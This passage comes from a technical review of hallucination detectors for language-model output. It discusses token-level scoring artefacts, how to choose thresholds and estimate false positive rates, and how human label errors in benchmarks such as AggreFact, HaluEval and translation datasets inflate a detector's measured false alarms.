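HalOmi's scoring makes this worse because a word made of several tokens receives the most suspicious score among them. Suppose a model writes "photosynthesis" in three tokens with source shares of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The word scores 0.3, as a short invented word might. Long or rare words tend to be split into more tokens, so they are more likely to cause false alarms. Comparing each token with others in the same position within a word might reduce the problem.

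Likelihood contrast has a similar problem with facts that an answer repeats. If the first sentence gives the year 1987 and the fourth repeats it, the scorer can copy the year from the first sentence without the source, so the fourth sentence looks less grounded.

### Choosing a threshold

AUC may not reflect how a detector behaves at the threshold a user needs. On the German–English dataset, ALTI+ had a slightly higher AUC than sequence log-probability for all hallucinations, yet it raised more false alarms at 90% recall.

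False positive rates can be estimated from AUC by assuming that the scores of sound and unsupported text follow bell curves of equal width. With Bouke's best AUC on RAGTruth, 0.745, likelihood contrast would flag 64% of the supported sentences when set to catch 90% of the unsupported ones, and 18% when set to catch half. The language-model judge, with an AUC of 0.853, would flag 42% and 7%. These estimates can be far off. For ALTI+, the same assumption predicts a false positive rate of 43% when the actual rate is 66%, probably because the scores of partial hallucinations form two clusters.

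Half the answers in Bouke's sample contained hallucinations, but only 13% of its sentences were unsupported. The share of unsupported sentences affects precision but not AUC, so balanced samples are acceptable for comparing detectors by AUC. Under the bell-curve assumption, a threshold that catches half the unsupported sentences would give the contrast a precision of about 29% on this sample. If 2% of sentences were unsupported, precision at that threshold would be about 5% for the contrast and 13% for the judge. Bouke therefore advises operators to set the threshold using a realistic share of unsupported text and the cost of reviewing each flag.

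A threshold that works on one kind of text may not work on another. Bouke's claim that likelihood contrast carries over unchanged to new benchmarks refers only to how the score is calculated. The study used a new threshold for each benchmark, so it doesn't show what would happen if an operator kept the old one.

Yeh and colleagues found that summaries generally had low hallucination scores, even when they contained errors. A threshold low enough to catch those errors would probably flag many sound answers in other tasks. Similarly, a threshold set for one language could flag sound translations in another, because the normal source share differs between languages.

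One way to control false alarms is to set the threshold using only sound text. For one part of their attention-based detector, Guerreiro and colleagues used a high percentile of the scores of translations that an automatic measure had rated as good. This method requires no examples of hallucinations, and a threshold at the 99.9th percentile flags 0.1% of such translations by construction. If that threshold also caught 60% of hallucinations, and 1 translation in 1,000 was hallucinated, about 37% of the flags would be right.

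The guarantee holds only while new text resembles the text the operator used to set the threshold. A change of language, topic or typical length could raise the rate at which sound text is flagged without warning, so the operator would have to check a sample of flagged text regularly. This approach also doesn't determine how many hallucinations the detector misses.

### Errors in the labels

Some apparent false alarms are real errors that human annotators missed. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) examined how this happens in collections of summaries. Under most definitions, a summary is faithful only if the source supports every sentence in it. But many collections have only one label for each summary, and an annotator may accept a summary because most of it is right.

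Zhang and colleagues had five language models judge each sentence of a summary as faithful (1) or unfaithful (0). They scored the summary by the minimum of these judgments, which follows the strict definition, and by the mean, which gives partial credit. A summary with two faithful sentences and one unfaithful one has a minimum of 0 and a mean of 0.67. They tested which score correlated better with the human labels in four collections.

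The mean matched the human labels better than the minimum did for all five models on two of the collections, and for three of the five on the other two. Mistakes by the models could also produce this pattern, because a single wrong judgment changes the minimum completely but the mean only a little. To rule this out, the researchers had an annotator label 492 sentences. The models' error rates ranged from about 10% to 29%, which was low enough for the test to remain valid.

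They also looked for specific mistakes in the labels. They selected summaries that humans had marked as faithful but in which all five models flagged the same one or more sentences. An annotator then checked the flagged sentences in up to 25 of these summaries per collection.

| Collection | Summaries labelled faithful that contain a sentence flagged by all five models | Flagged sentences confirmed as unfaithful |
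|---|---|---|
| AggreFact, CNN/DailyMail | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact, other sources | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 14% | 24 of 27 |

Label errors therefore seem to be rare in one part of AggreFact and very common in another. The true rates could be higher than these figures, because an error counted only if all five models detected it. Some of the confirmed cases had causes other than annotators giving partial credit. In HaluEval, many came from website text, such as navigation menus, that had ended up in the summaries.

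Wrong labels inflate a detector's measured false positive rate. If a share ε of the texts labelled sound are actually ungrounded, the measured rate is

(1 − ε)f + εr

where f is the true false positive rate and r is the recall. For a detector with a true rate of 10% and a recall of 80%, mislabelling 12% of the sound texts would raise the measured rate to 18%. A better detector suffers more, because it catches more of the errors that the annotators missed.

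Wrong labels may substantially inflate LUMINA's false positive rate. If they also caused 32% of its false alarms on Llama 2 13B's answers, correcting them would lower the rate there from 19% to about 13%. This correction is rough because it relies on GPT-5's classification of 50 cases drawn from the whole test.

Translation labels are also uncertain, even though hallucination is defined more narrowly in translation. Three annotators judged 602 sentence pairs for Dale and colleagues' rewriting experiment and agreed only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). When there was no majority, as in 20 cases, the researchers counted the translation as a hallucination. ALTI+ raised only 51 to 64 false alarms for fully detached hallucinations, so a few dozen disputed labels could change the false positive rate considerably.
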